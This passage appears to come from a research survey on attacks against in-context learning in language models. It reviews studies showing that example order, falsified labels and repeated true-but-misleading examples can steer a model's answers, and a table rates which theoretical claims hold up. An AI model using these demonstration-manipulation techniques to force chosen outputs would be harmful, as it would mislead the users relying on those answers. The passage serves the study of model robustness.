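The order of examples affects a language model's performance nearly as much as the choice of examples, so someone who can only rearrange them can still influence the model. Order would have no effect on a model that simply added up its examples. *Order Matters* (2025) found that choosing new examples changed performance only about 14% more than shuffling the old ones, in tests that included Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5-nano. Larger models were slightly more stable overall, although GPT-5-nano seemed more sensitive to order than the other small models.

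*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) used examples with written-out reasoning and compared five random orders of each set. On reasoning tasks, results varied more between orders as the number of examples rose, whereas earlier studies of other tasks had found that this variation shrank. The increase also appeared in models designed for reasoning. An attacker could search for the worst order instead of using a random one, without making any example false.

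The effect of scale probably depends on the attack. Gao and Gao cite a finding by Wei and colleagues (2023) that only large models follow examples whose labels contradict the meaning of the words. This ability helps an attacker who falsifies labels. But the larger GPT-2 models did better than the smaller ones when the attack repeated true sentences.

The attacks by Jiang, Qiang, Li and their colleagues used models released between 2019 and 2024, so their success rates are not estimates for the most capable models of 2026. They do show which parts of the theory have some support outside the simplified setting:

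| Claim from the simplified models | Evidence from language models | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered examples can force a chosen answer | Almost complete success with eight altered examples (Qiang and colleagues) | Supported |
| One altered example always suffices | One ordinary false example has a large but variable effect (Gao and Gao); two altered examples often fail (Qiang and colleagues) | Doubtful for attacks limited to text |
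| True statements can mislead, and more copies mislead more | Factual questions in GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2 (Jiang and colleagues) | Supported, but the mechanism may be word association |
| The order of the examples makes no difference | Large effects of order (Shen and colleagues; *Order Matters*) | Contradicted |
| The model takes exact gradient steps on the examples | Sensitivity to order (Shen and colleagues) | Contradicted; an approximate version remains open |
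| More layers protect against true but misleading examples | Larger GPT-2 models resist longer (Li and colleagues) | Unresolved, because the models also differ in width |

Two other results from the simplified models are hard to state for a language model. Li and colleagues' bound depends on the number of examples in a training prompt, but ordinary text isn't divided into prompts with a fixed number of examples. Kumano's guarantee assumes a limit on how far an attacker can move the query's vector, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning whatever the distance between the vectors.
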